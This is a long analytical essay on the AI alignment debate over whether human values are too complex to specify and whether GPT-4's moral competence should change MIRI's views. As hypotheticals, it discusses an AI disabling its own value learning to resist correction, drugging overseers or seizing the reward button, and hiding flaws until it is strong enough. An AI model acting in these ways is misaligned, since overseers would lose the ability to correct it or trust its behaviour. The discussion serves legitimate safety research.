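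He didn't really argue for this in the essay. He asked readers to assume it, writing that a full defence relied on three quarters of his blog posts. Soares also stated the thesis without defending it, but he explained how an omission could do so much damage. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that a system optimising some variables will often push the variables it ignores to extreme values. If people care about one of the ignored variables, the result can be terrible.

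Hibbard's objective, for example, counts human-shaped things that look happy but ignores their size and moral worth. A machine with 1,000 tonnes of material has enough for about 14,000 people at 70 kilograms each. If a one-gram doll can trigger the recogniser, the same material is enough for a billion dolls, which would score 70,000 times as high. In everyday life, nearly everything that looks happy and human is a person, so nobody would notice that the objective had left anything out. Forbidding dolls wouldn't solve the problem, since the machine would still seek the highest count and would turn to the next most efficient method, such as drugging people.

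The best evidence Soares gives for this mechanism is a real experiment. Bird and Layzell (2002) used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection, to evolve a circuit that oscillates. Instead of an ordinary oscillator, the search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines, a possibility the researchers hadn't considered. This supports the idea that a search will exploit whatever its designers failed to mention, but it doesn't show that human values in particular are fragile. Experiments can help answer that question, since people can run a strong search against a learned measure of value and inspect the results.

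Fragility also depends on how hard the system optimises. In a footnote, Soares calls it a promising idea to build a system that optimises less forcefully, though he doesn't pursue it. A machine with Hibbard's objective would do much less damage if it picked an ordinary, decent way of making people happy than if it searched for the best possible score.

Common sense has nothing quite like this. Brittleness comes closest, since MYCIN's advice about cholera could have killed a patient. But a program that doesn't know about peanut butter usually makes mistakes only about peanut butter. It also makes them by accident, whereas a strong optimiser looks for whatever its objective omits, because that is often where the high scores are. Every useful program so far has lacked many commonsense facts.

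### Understanding without pursuing

Soares compared a machine that understands its builders' intentions to people who understand evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasant because sex leads to reproduction, but learning this doesn't change people's desires or convince them that contraception is wrong. In the same way, a machine might work out exactly what its builders intended and have no reason to do it, so the builders also have to make it pursue what they intended.

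The closest parallel to this in the commonsense debate is Feigenbaum's assumption that an agent that understands its user will serve him, and no one in that debate tested it. Training on text rewards a network for knowing what people want, but not for wanting the same things.

Learning what to value also raises a difficulty that learning facts doesn't. Armstrong (2015) pointed out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent learning new values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn and how much it tries to manipulate the process. Soares gives the example of a machine that places a high value on mechanical dolls that imitate happiness. It can predict that further training would lower that value and lead to fewer dolls. If it can remove the part of itself that learns values, then doing so is the best choice by its current values.

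A machine usually does have an incentive to correct false beliefs. A delivery robot with the wrong map would do badly at deliveries or at burglary, so almost any objective gives it a reason to fix the map. There is also a short general method for learning facts, at least in theory. Soares and Fallenstein describe Ray Solomonoff's 1964 version, in which a learner considers every world that a computer program could generate, favours the simplest ones that fit the evidence, and is judged by its predictions. By contrast, Arbital's article says that values lack a central core of this kind. If so, very different machines should end up with much the same beliefs about glass and water, and about what people like, but there is no similar reason to expect them to like the same things.

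This shows only that understanding is not enough, not that a trained machine will ignore what it understands. Armstrong also claimed to have fully solved the manipulation problem for one kind of agent, which represents its uncertainty about values as probabilities over possible utility functions, but he warned that this design might be too restrictive.

### The claims side by side

| Claim about values | Commonsense counterpart | What happened to the counterpart |
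|---|---|---|
| They have a long description | Lenat thought that common sense ran to millions of facts | Still plausible, since the models that learned it are very large |
| Nobody can write them out by hand | The Dreyfus brothers said this of common sense | Right so far, judging by Cyc |
| Examples may teach the wrong concept | The Dreyfus brothers said that examples don't settle what counts as the same type | Much less of a problem than expected once models had read enough text, though they still pick up accidental cues |
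| Leaving out a small part can be ruinous | None; brittleness is the closest, but a missing fact usually does local damage | No counterpart to test |
| A system can understand them and not pursue them | None; Feigenbaum assumed the opposite, but about programs that only gave advice | No counterpart to test |

The table leaves out Lenat's claim about learning from text, the claim that failed most clearly, because Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say the same about values. The worry about examples comes closest, because it also concerns what a machine can learn from data. Yudkowsky's joke about reading the Web is similar, but it was about intelligence, not values.

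### Long on its own, short given a model

One might think that values can't have a long description if a machine can produce good moral judgments from a short request. But this confuses two quantities. Let V be a function that rates outcomes the way people would, and let K(V) be its description length. Let W be a model that has already learned about people, such as a language model, and let K(V given W) be the conditional description length of V when W is already available. The two are related by a simple rule:

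`K(V) ≤ K(W) + K(V given W) + a small overhead`

The rule holds because one way to produce V from nothing is to produce W first and then run a program that gets V out of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that K(V) is a billion bits, K(W) is a trillion, and K(V given W) is 5,000. The last two add up to far more than a billion, so the numbers satisfy the rule. But if K(W) were only a million bits, the program that gets V out of W would have to be at least about 999 million bits long. When a model makes a long description short to state, most of that description is in the model, where training put it.

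Five thousand bits is about 625 characters of plain text, or roughly a hundred words, which is enough to ask a model how a thoughtful person who fully understood a situation would rate an outcome. If the model's answers matched what people care about, the request plus a little code would be a program for V. Similarly, a cat recogniser has a long description, but given a trained network, it can be described in a few words as "the output labelled cat".

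Yudkowsky and Soares had seen versions of this point. The essay on wishes says that if a genie shares all your standards of judgment, you can wish for it to do what you should wish for. The wish can be this short because the genie already contains the rest of the information. Soares wrote in 2015 that a machine with a good enough model of people might already have the information it needs about what they care about, "given that the right question is asked." The 2023 essay that quotes the cat passage also quotes a more explicit Arbital page, which says that a function that works out V from all the available evidence is plausibly much simpler than V written down directly. The page adds that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had failed immediately.

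So a large K(V) was never a good reason to think that machines could not learn human values. A small K(V given W) doesn't guarantee success either, because a short program can be hard to find. A ten-digit phone number contains only about 33 bits, but you can't work out a stranger's number by thinking about it. Many short programs also produce something close to V. Given a good model of people, "what this person would approve of if he understood everything" is about as short as "what he will say he approves of" or "what will make him look pleased." These give the same answer in most ordinary situations, so a set of ordinary examples may not show which one a machine has learned. They differ when a machine is good enough at persuading or fooling people to get their approval without doing what they wanted.

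## The case that the collapse should change minds about values

If a trained model already contains most of the description of human values, a short request might be enough to get it out. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this had more or less happened, and that Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger should revise their views. People were already disputing whether they should, because OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to follow directions and keep within moral limits pretty well.

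### Barnett's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. MIRI's researchers presented value specification as a hard problem in its own right. Value specification, which they also called value identification, means producing a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad.
2. The main reason they gave for the difficulty was that human values are complex.
3. GPT-4 can tell people openly which outcomes are good and which are bad, about as well as an ordinary person can.
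4. So this part of the problem was easier than they had portrayed it, and they should expect it to be somewhat easier to make AI do what people want.

Barnett's argument is easy to mistake for a worse one, so in a note at the top of the essay he asks readers not to conclude that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values. He agrees that its researchers never thought so, and that they always saw getting an AI to care about those values as an additional difficulty. He also doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

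Barnett's claim falls between saying that an AI understands human values and saying that it cares about them. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still be no help to its programmers, because it could lie to them or say nothing. Solving value specification would give the programmers a function that they could consult about any outcome and, in principle, give to a separate program to maximise. Barnett argues that GPT-4 answers when people ask, in words they can read and check.

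He supports the first two steps with MIRI's own writing. Arbital's page on value identification lists complexity of value as a central foreseen difficulty. Yudkowsky included the complexity of value among five theses that he said seemed to imply a large extra difficulty in making AI friendly. Soares wrote in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." This is good evidence that MIRI saw two problems, though its critics and defenders often remember only one.

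The essay's third step relies on Barnett's experience with GPT-4, which gave him reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what he meant instead of what he literally said. He reported no test scores, but he offered to bet against anyone who thought AI systems of the near future would be less reliable than people at this.

On Arbital, MIRI had asked for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 instead took a paragraph written by a person who had already decided what to mention. If a description of the mother's rescue in Yudkowsky's story leaves out her burns, the model will probably rate the rescue as good. Barnett expected later models that handle pictures and sound to judge outcomes more directly, which would narrow the gap between the two tasks without closing it.

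### Mickey's broom

Barnett's best evidence for the first step is a talk that Soares gave at Google. In the transcript, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017), Soares retells the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares imagines that Mickey did this by writing a program that picks the action with the highest expected score it can find in the time it has.

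Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. After a few trips the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, so its expected score is 0.999. It can't be certain, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If one more pail raises the probability to 99.95%, the expected score rises by 0.0005, and since the score doesn't depend on wet floors, the broom goes back to the well. Now suppose Mickey had also subtracted 0.2 for a flooded room, and another pail has a 10% chance of causing a flood. The flood risk would lower the expected score by 0.02, forty times what the pail adds, so the broom would stop.

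Soares pointed out that Mickey left many things he cares about out of the broom's score, and that he told the broom to make its expected score as high as possible, which turned a modest-looking task into an open-ended one. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic."

Barnett reads the scene as a failure of specification, because the broom diligently pursues its objective but the objective is wrong. He also points out that Soares divided the critical work into designing a process that learns people's values and turns them into an objective, and making sure that the machine's search for actions is really aimed at that objective. Someone who had always thought that only the second part was hard would probably not have described the work this way.

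A remark by Soares that Barnett doesn't quote supports Barnett even better. Soares imagined being handed a box that can optimise any mathematical function he describes. He said he could use it to cause a random catastrophe, but didn't know how to use it to do any good. The box does exactly what he asks, so his problem is knowing which function to ask for, not motivating the box.

For Soares, the most important part was being able to look inside a system and confirm that it is really pursuing the targets its builders trained it towards. He expected its actual targets to differ from those by default, just as natural selection rewarded only the passing on of genes but produced people who want love, beauty and good food. He doesn't say in the talk that specification was the harder part. So the talk is strong evidence for Barnett's first step, but hardly any evidence about how much easier the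 whole problem becomes when specification gets easier.

### How good a judge has to be

MIRI's defenders can object that human-level judgment is too low a bar, since an extremely powerful machine might need a far better guide than an ordinary person's opinions. Barnett calls this higher standard unreasonable and says it doesn't fit what MIRI's researchers wrote. In the essay about the Outcome Pump, the wish had to contain all the judgments "you would make," and Yudkowsky placed those judgments in an ordinary brain. Barnett doesn't find it credible that Yudkowsky meant the judgments of some ideal person.

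Yudkowsky once proposed a higher standard called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Barnett treats it as a hope for a world where everything else has gone well, not as the minimum for survival. For the minimum, he cites a later essay in which Yudkowsky said he wasn't asking for exact human values, only for an AI that would almost certainly not kill everyone.

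This is a good answer to anyone who demands moral perfection, but a weaker one to the worry about strong optimisation. The man outside the burning building can judge a handful of outcomes he understands. Soares's box would search an enormous number of inputs for the highest-rated one, and if the ratings came from GPT-4, the winner might be a description that GPT-4 rates far too highly. An ordinary person's ratings would have the same weakness. Barnett defines the problem as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely," and he lists another difficulty MIRI discussed, which is that the highest-scoring outcome tends to be an extreme one that nobody had in mind. He doesn't explain how GPT-4's judgements would survive that kind of search.

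He has shown that a standard of ordinary human judgement fits the essay on wishes, and GPT-4 came much closer to that standard than most people expected in 2007. Whether such a judge is good enough depends on how it is used. It might do very well as a check on a system that proposes ordinary plans, but badly as the sole target of a powerful search.

### Which would come first

Barnett guesses that careful people overrated this difficulty because they expected machines to understand language only just before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. By then it would be too late to use that understanding to make the AI safe.

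He cites two pieces of evidence. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English," and Yudkowsky replied that this was well said and he would try to remember it. Bensinger has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not predict that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it could match people in general scientific ability. He called this an update to some of their models of AI. One line of praise for a phrase is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, but Bensinger's admission is quite direct.

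According to a reviewer of Barnett's essay, it matters that AI could put human values into a convenient form before superintelligence arrived. In 2007, he wrote, people in this circle knew a superintelligence could do this, but they expected it to kill them, so this was no use. By 2023, a language model could do it roughly, without killing anyone.

The same assumption shaped an earlier exchange with Ernest Davis, who helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that giving a machine a sense of morality would be very difficult. Davis replied in a review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the following year), that understanding ethics as people now understand it is "actually one of the easier problems facing AI." This is a striking opinion from someone who spent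 his career on how hard common sense is, and he gave two reasons for it.

Bostrom had compared the difficulty of defining moral terms with that of computer vision. Davis pointed out that vision is a central problem of AI, and that Bostrom was assuming someone would solve it. If the machine will have solved vision, the comparison gives no reason to think it will be stuck on ethics. Davis also noted that Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator. Manipulating people requires knowing what they consider moral, so such a machine must already have the understanding that Bostrom thought was so hard to supply.

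Davis then suggested that programmers name some admirable people whose biographies the machine has read on the web, and who are dead, so that it can't influence their opinions. The programmers would instruct the machine, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis meant this only as a minimum to stop a machine from enslaving or exterminating people, and he said it would be completely impossible until AI had a very powerful understanding. The rule's description length is only a dozen words and a list of names, because the machine's knowledge of those people supplies the rest of the description.

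Davis went wrong in the next step. He wrote that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see why getting it to follow that morality would be technically difficult. Bensinger correctly replied in February 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that a machine could come to understand morality without becoming moral, and nothing in Davis's review answers this.

Bensinger's other points matter more for Barnett's case. He argued that people can easily see whether a program is getting better at vision but disagree about ethics, and that a machine that fails at ethics is no less powerful. He also took up Davis's rule, with Gandhi as the admirable person. If the programmers write the rule before they have an advanced AI, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they will make mistakes. If they wait and let the AI work out what Gandhi would want, they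 must already have made it trustworthy, or they can't tell whether its answer is honest.

This dilemma has only two stages, one in which no machine knows who Gandhi was and one in which the machine that knows is already dangerous. Language models added a stage in between. GPT-4 could give a sensible account of what Gandhi would have disapproved of, but it was far too weak to overpower anyone. Programmers could use it to judge another system's plans, or to help train that system, without first solving the problem of trusting a superintelligence. Bensinger's question about honesty still applies, because a model's answers can be wrong or slanted, but people can test a weak model repeatedly and survive its mistakes. This is probably the most important way the collapse of the commonsense bottleneck bears on the argument about values, though it matters less if the period between useful understanding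 and dangerous ability turns out to be short.

Davis remained unconvinced of the risk. AI Impacts, a research group, interviewed him in 2019 for a project on people who were relatively optimistic about advanced AI. *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* (Long, 2019) describes him as doubtful that the risks from superintelligence were large and tractable enough to deserve dedicated work.

### Wentworth's estimate

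John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want), made the clearest early forecast that prediction would produce a usable concept of human values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), he asked what would happen if AI continued on its current path.

He began with a thought experiment that makes the problem look hard. A program that simulated every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could say where. Using those values as a target requires locating them, and good prediction isn't enough to do that.

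The same is true of trees in a simulated forest. Yet researchers had found that neural networks trained for prediction often contain something simple that responds to trees, such as one neuron or a combination of a few. Wentworth thought this was because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever about a thing matters at a distance. Nobody can detect the position of each molecule in an oak from across a field, because noise in the air between swamps that information. A network with limited capacity therefore does better by keeping the summary and dropping the rest. He thought that "human" is this kind of concept too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

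Wentworth worried more about the next step, which is to train the system further on data that only approximates what people want, such as ratings of its behaviour. A system that already has a concept of human values could score well by using that concept, or by learning how the ratings are produced and aiming for high ones. The data therefore has to be good enough to lead the system to the concept, but too poor for the system to work out the rating process. Wentworth wasn't sure that any data would meet both conditions. He gave this step a 10% to 20% chance of success if the first step succeeded, and thought it would usually fail by producing a system that training had shaped to look as if it worked.

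Multiplying the two gives 7% to 14%, which fits his overall figure of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, because an AI aligned by luck would then have to help align its successors.

With these numbers, somebody can accept nearly all of Barnett's evidence and remain worried. If language models had made the first step certain, the product would rise to between 10% and 20%. That relative increase of about 40% is a real change of mind, but failure would still be much more likely than success. A reader who thinks the second step has a good chance would get a much more optimistic answer from the same calculation.

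### Literal machines

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, had made the more sweeping claim that the disaster stories were incoherent. The title of his paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014), comes from Gary Marcus's scenario in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a drip. Loosemore found it very odd that a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that kindness might mean forcing people into something against their will.

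Loosemore's main argument was that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers would be telling it that the drip was such an error. If it went ahead anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they were not. He thought that a machine with a flaw this deep would never become superintelligent, or would notice the flaw and redesign itself. In his longer version the next year, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he stressed that this argument did not depend on the machine sharing human values.

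A reader of that version gave the best reply, which also counts against Hibbard's smile recogniser. If programmers build a machine to maximise some formula for benevolence, B001, the machine has no reason to abandon B001 when it learns that they meant something else. Loosemore answered that this merely repeated the standard argument that his paper had demolished, but the reader was right. A machine that doubts its own reasoning will check again whether the drip raises B001, and if it does, the machine will still favour the drip.

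Loosemore made a stronger argument on a smaller point. Yudkowsky had considered having the machine check its plans with the programmers, and had warned that a machine built to maximise their satisfaction might rewire their brains instead. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check before it acts would rewire anyone's brain before checking. A designer can give checking top priority and rank efficiency far below it. This helps, but the designer must also specify what counts as checking.

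He was also right about the kind of machine to expect. He blamed the scenarios on a picture of AI as a logic engine with its goals written as explicit statements. He expected real intelligence to come from systems more like neural networks, where many weak constraints act together and no single statement can ruin everything. Language models are much closer to these systems than to logic engines.

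Barnett made a similar complaint. A year after his essay, he wrote that he hadn't changed his mind, but that he had been careless with his language and that answering MIRI on its own terms had been a mistake. He restated one of his main ideas without the term "value identification." He said that around 2015, people discussing AI safety, particularly on LessWrong, commonly believed that designers would give an AI a specific goal, which it would follow exactly. They often imagined the goal as a formula in a programming language, and sometimes as an English instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can." They thought that because the goal would be subtly wrong, following it to its logical extreme would be catastrophic. Language models usually do what the user meant, so he concluded that the concern was misguided in that specific sense when applied to current models.

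The restatement is easier to check against everyday experience, because anybody can ask a model to do something and see whether it takes the request too literally. As history, it is a little unfair, at least to MIRI, since Soares had been saying since 2015 that machines would have to learn values rather than have them written in as code. It also changes the claim. The original argument was about whether a model can tell people what is good, and it left out the model's own motives. The restatement is about how models behave, and a model that does what its user meant in millions of ordinary requests may do so for reasons that would not hold if it would gain more by doing something else.

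## The case that it should change little

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered Barnett, mostly in comments under his essay and under Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on wishes. They agree that GPT-4 understands a good deal about what people want. But they had always expected machines to understand this eventually, and they don't think that understanding makes a powerful machine much more likely to want the same things.

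### What a machine has to want

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay. He wrote that people were citing it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values, and that this was false. He said he would have used an AI as the example if he had meant to show what AIs can't do, and the Outcome Pump isn't one. His point was that human values have a long description. He thought this mattered to a larger argument because it affects how much must go into a superintelligence's goals.

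Yudkowsky explained the larger argument in a comment later that year. He distinguished a system's belief function, which covers what it expects to happen, from its utility function, which covers what it steers towards. The distinction is roughly David Hume's between "is" and "ought." He supposed that describing what people want takes 13,333 bits, an arbitrary number, and said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be about the same problem. He argued that those bits have to get into the utility function, and that a machine that has them only among its beliefs is no safer. He was even willing to suppose that people could supply the bits by answering 13,333 yes-or-no questions, which would take 37 hours at ten seconds each. For him the hard part is making a machine want what the answers describe.

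He compared better understanding to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. If anyone could build such a machine, it might well contain smooth bearings, but friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle. He also said that if asked in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would want done about the mother in the burning building, he would have said yes without hesitation. Barnett doesn't doubt this, and there is no good reason to.

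Barnett replied that a usable function makes the remaining job easier. Getting an AI to care about all of human value is hard because human value is complicated, but "whatever this function returns" is a simple thing to care about. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can put a function directly into an AI's motives. The function has to exist as some physical thing, such as a person pressing a button, and an AI that experiments will find that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces the signal. Barnett expected that people could keep control of the signal, since judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and weaker AI tools can help with the judging. GPT-4's skill at moral questions doesn't settle this disagreement about the future, but it helps Barnett's side a little, because a good judge is one of the things his plan needs.

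### What complexity adds to the argument

If the hard part is making a machine want anything in particular, it's not obvious why it matters how long a description of human values is. Commenters gave two separate reasons. The first is that a long description is hard to convey to a machine. GPT-4 weakens this reason, since "ask GPT-4 what is good" is short. The second is that a machine gets its values from whatever process builds it, and if nobody knows how to steer that process, it will tend to produce simple values, so complicated ones like ours are unlikely to arise by accident. GPT-4's understanding of human values doesn't weaken this second reason.

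Another commenter pointed out that complexity adds little to the second version either. If a process picks blindly among descriptions 100 bits long, its chance of hitting the right one is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. With 13,333 bits the chance is far smaller, but the process will almost certainly miss either way. This may be why Yudkowsky treats a hundred bits and a billion as nearly the same problem. The second version therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can steer the process, but people who train language models do steer it to some extent.

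A third commenter made the best technical case against Barnett, arguing that the difficulty of pointing to human values matters only relative to that of pointing to other objectives that would do equally well in training. Suppose that, given a trained model, it takes 5,000 bits to point to "what people want" and 4,990 to point to "what gets high ratings from people." If each extra bit halves the chance that training lands on an objective, the wrong one is 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely. Now suppose a better model cuts the two lengths to 500 and 490 bits. Both objectives are about ten times shorter to state, but the wrong one is still about 1,000 times as likely because the difference is still 10 bits.

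This example shows that shortening the description of human values need not improve the odds. It doesn't show that the wrong objective wins, because the numbers are invented and real training doesn't favour objectives strictly by length. The same commenter saw a hopeful sign in language models: predicting text may be easier to point to than human values, so training might produce a system that only predicts. But it might also produce one that behaves well in training because it has some other long-term goal and is waiting for a chance to pursue it. The commenter thought it was unclear which of these is easier to point to.

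Several people objected that Yudkowsky was describing GPT-4 wrongly. Models trained to follow instructions generally carry out requests as well as understand them. One commenter asked what evidence anyone has that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. GPT-4 learned by predicting text, but this doesn't settle the question, because that training doesn't determine how the model makes its predictions. Someone on the other side answered that an exact emulation of a human brain would certainly have preferences, but that any other AI would probably need roughly human-level abilities before it had them in a meaningful sense. If that's right, GPT-4's behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence about what stronger systems will want.

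### Choosing what to aim at

In his reply to Barnett, Soares said he could "only barely maybe half-see" why it mattered that a language model can answer ethical questions. He then tried to state Barnett's argument. Perhaps Barnett thought that the earlier Soares had expected it to take a lot of work before an AI could say what to do when Alice is in labour and needs to get to hospital, and your car has a flat tyre. On this argument, since GPT-4 handles such questions without special work, values must be easier to extract from human writing than Soares had thought, so the problem is somewhat easier. Barnett said this was the closest of Soares's attempts to what he meant.

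Soares was not persuaded. He wrote that the hard part of value specification is finding concepts that would still be good if a very powerful system pushed them as far as they would go, and that knowing to call an ambulance for Alice was never the hard part. He argued that people would also need much more than the abilities they use to answer questions about Alice, even if a careful group had a very long time to work out what kind of future would be wonderful. He put the whole job of choosing a goal worth pursuing at under 20% of the problem, and has said that most of the rest is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

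Barnett then asked whether ordinary people can find concepts that are safe to aim at. Soares said they can't do so directly, or in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could use. But he accepted that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by telling the machine to work out what they would choose after long thought. He said such indirection was probably the right outline of a solution to the immense task of describing goodness to a computer, though he expected the details to be difficult.

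This concession means Soares no longer regards the length of the description as a serious obstacle, if he ever did. He worries instead about whether the machine is told to do what a careful human would choose or what GPT-4's picture of a human would choose. These instructions lead to very different results. Small flaws in the picture would compound over a long chain of reasoning, and the outcome could be much worse.

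Barnett had asked for something people can do that language models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, asking it what superintelligent machines should do, and seeing whether it comes up with anything like Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He predicted that the next generation of models would fail. The prediction is concrete, but it's awkward to check because it needs a specially trained model, and Soares himself called it only tangentially a test of the ability he cared about. It would test original thinking more than moral judgement.

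In 2023 he gave a figure of 20% without deriving it, and none of the passages from 2007 to 2017 discussed below contains a figure.

### Two senses of "human values"

One commenter thought the two sides meant different things by "human values." Barnett and most of the commenters meant what you learn by asking people what they value, or what they would do in various situations. MIRI's researchers meant what people would endorse after long reflection. A model trained only on writing from 1700 might get the first kind right, accurately reporting that many people of the time accepted slavery, but it would tell us little about what those people would have concluded after hearing every argument.

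GPT-4 can supply values in the first sense, and so can a stranger on the street. Values in the second sense have to be worked out, because many of the questions haven't come up yet and people would need new concepts to answer them. The commenter thought this was about as hard as making original discoveries in science, which put it far beyond GPT-4. This argument ties the missing ability to general intelligence, though, so if a later model can make scientific discoveries unaided, there is less reason to doubt that it could also work out what people would conclude. The commenter was also unsure whether the second sense is coherent. Two people who reflect for a thousand years may end up disagreeing, and the order in which they hear the arguments might affect what each concludes.

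Barnett agreed that values in the second sense would be ideal, but noted that Yudkowsky had advised against attempting that ideal first. On Arbital, Yudkowsky had recommended starting with a "task AGI," a system that does a limited job, such as curing cancer, without killing patients or causing other harm. He had suggested that this might lower the difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult." Values in the first sense provide much of the guidance a system needs for a limited job. Almost everyone already agrees, without long reflection, that curing cancer shouldn't involve kidnapping test subjects. So GPT-4's abilities matter much more if people intend to give AI limited jobs than if they intend to give it control of the future.

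### Understanding that arrives too late

Bensinger gave the best-known version of the reply in *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), long before language models. He was answering people like Loosemore, who said that a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" is too stupid to be dangerous, and that one clever enough to understand it can simply be told to do it.

Bensinger's answer depends on the order of events. Programmers write a fairly simple program, which he called a seed, and the seed improves itself until it is superintelligent. The seed's objective has to be in place at the start, when neither the seed nor its programmers fully understand human values. By the time the machine understands them perfectly, it is already pursuing the objective the programmers wrote, and it has no reason to replace it with a better one. The programmers can't ask the finished machine how to write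 the seed, because the seed has to exist first.

Bensinger argued that telling a seed AI "when you're clever enough to understand friendliness, become friendly" would not remove the need to specify friendliness. Programmers would have to put that instruction into code too, so they would need to give the AI some criterion for recognising friendliness. If the criterion is slightly off, the AI will follow it and turn itself into the wrong thing.

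He gave three reasons to expect a dangerous machine before a way to make one friendly. Far more people were working on making AI capable than on making it friendly. Intelligence is useful for almost any goal and friendliness for hardly any, so people in a hurry will build intelligence. And a slightly better program can go on improving itself, but a partly friendly machine that edits its own morals is as likely to make them worse as better.

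Bensinger accepts that he didn't foresee language models changing this order of events. He and Yudkowsky have both said that they never claimed to know how AI would develop, only roughly where it would end up. Bensinger compared this to predicting that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, which is easier than predicting when. He would consider early understanding very good news if someone showed how to use it on the central problem, but he hasn't yet seen how.

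One of MIRI's defenders put the same challenge more sharply. A program that calls GPT-4 and asks what's good is short, but so is one that dials a random number and asks whoever answers, and nobody thinks the second program solves the problem. Critics replied that the comparison fails because the person on the phone is slower than the machine, knows less, and can't follow its reasons, whereas a language model can be part of the machine it guides and use the same knowledge. I think the critics have the stronger argument, since phoning a stranger fails mainly for those reasons. But putting the language model inside the machine creates a new problem, because the rest of the machine can influence it more easily.

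Sixteen days after Barnett's essay appeared, Zack M. Davis (a different person from Ernest Davis) published *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a debate between two characters called Doomimir and Simplicia. Seth Herd, who reviewed Barnett's essay, thought the Doomimir and Simplicia dialogues did much better at identifying what the two sides disagree about.

Yudkowsky and Soares have not become more hopeful, and titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more optimistic, because it argues that AIs with strange motives might still be reliable enough for practical use. But it also says that relying on such AIs to turn down chances at power would be extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people. The disagreement is mostly about how relying on them would turn out, and hardly at all about how well AIs understand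 people.

### What the passages from 2007 to 2017 support

Both sides agree that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. They disagree about whether MIRI also treated value specification as a separate hard problem, and whether GPT-4 has made that problem easier. A passage showing that MIRI took understanding for granted can therefore still support Barnett on specification.

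Yudkowsky's note on his 2007 essay about wishes is accurate about what the essay argues, because the wish-granting pump has no mind and so can't show what an AI would fail to understand. Bensinger added that a pump that could hold a conversation would still need the right content in its goals. But the user's wish goes wrong because he asks for the wrong thing and the pump delivers exactly that. Many readers took the essay to be about this failure of specification. Barnett says he doesn't dispute the essay's literal point, only people's use of it to argue that AI would be hard to control. One reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* found it implausible that the story wasn't about AI at all. The reviewer has a point, since Yudkowsky also discusses what more powerful and intelligent genies would do. The reviewer added that someone who read the essays in 2024 has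 a better idea of what is in them than someone who read them in 2008.

Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard (2008) is the best early passage for Barnett's case. Yudkowsky called the real problem one of communication, of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" that no training data given to an AI in its "childhood" could fully settle. This treats specification as central and also raises a concern about timing. But his reason was that the future will contain cases nobody has imagined, which people would have to argue about before they knew the answer. That is the second sense of "human values," which GPT-4's sensible answers to familiar questions mostly don't address.

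"The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" (Bensinger, 2013) describes a genie that cares too much about the objective it was given. It follows that objective exactly and doesn't care what the programmers meant. As Barnett noticed, this is nearly the opposite of what the title suggests, a machine that understands an order and ignores it. Mickey's broom fails in the same way as Bensinger's genie, so Barnett is right about this passage.

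Two other parts of the essay also help him. Bensinger listed problems with the plan of first teaching a machine what sentences mean and then telling it to satisfy people's preferences. He wrote that this seemed at least as hard as programming in friendliness directly, and that the meanings of ordinary sentences might turn out to be thousands of unrelated problems. Language models learned most of these meanings from text. He also wrote that it's hard to set up training that rewards a machine for giving better and better answers to ethical dilemmas. Developers now train models on people's ratings of their answers, which comes fairly close, although it rewards answers people like, which aren't necessarily right.

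The essay also supports MIRI's case, because it says plainly that no amount of understanding will change a machine's objective. In a comment beneath it, someone warned that a flawed design may work well while the AI is weaker than people, and that the AI may have a reason to hide the flaw until it is stronger. This explanation for GPT-4's good behaviour was therefore published ten years before the model was released.

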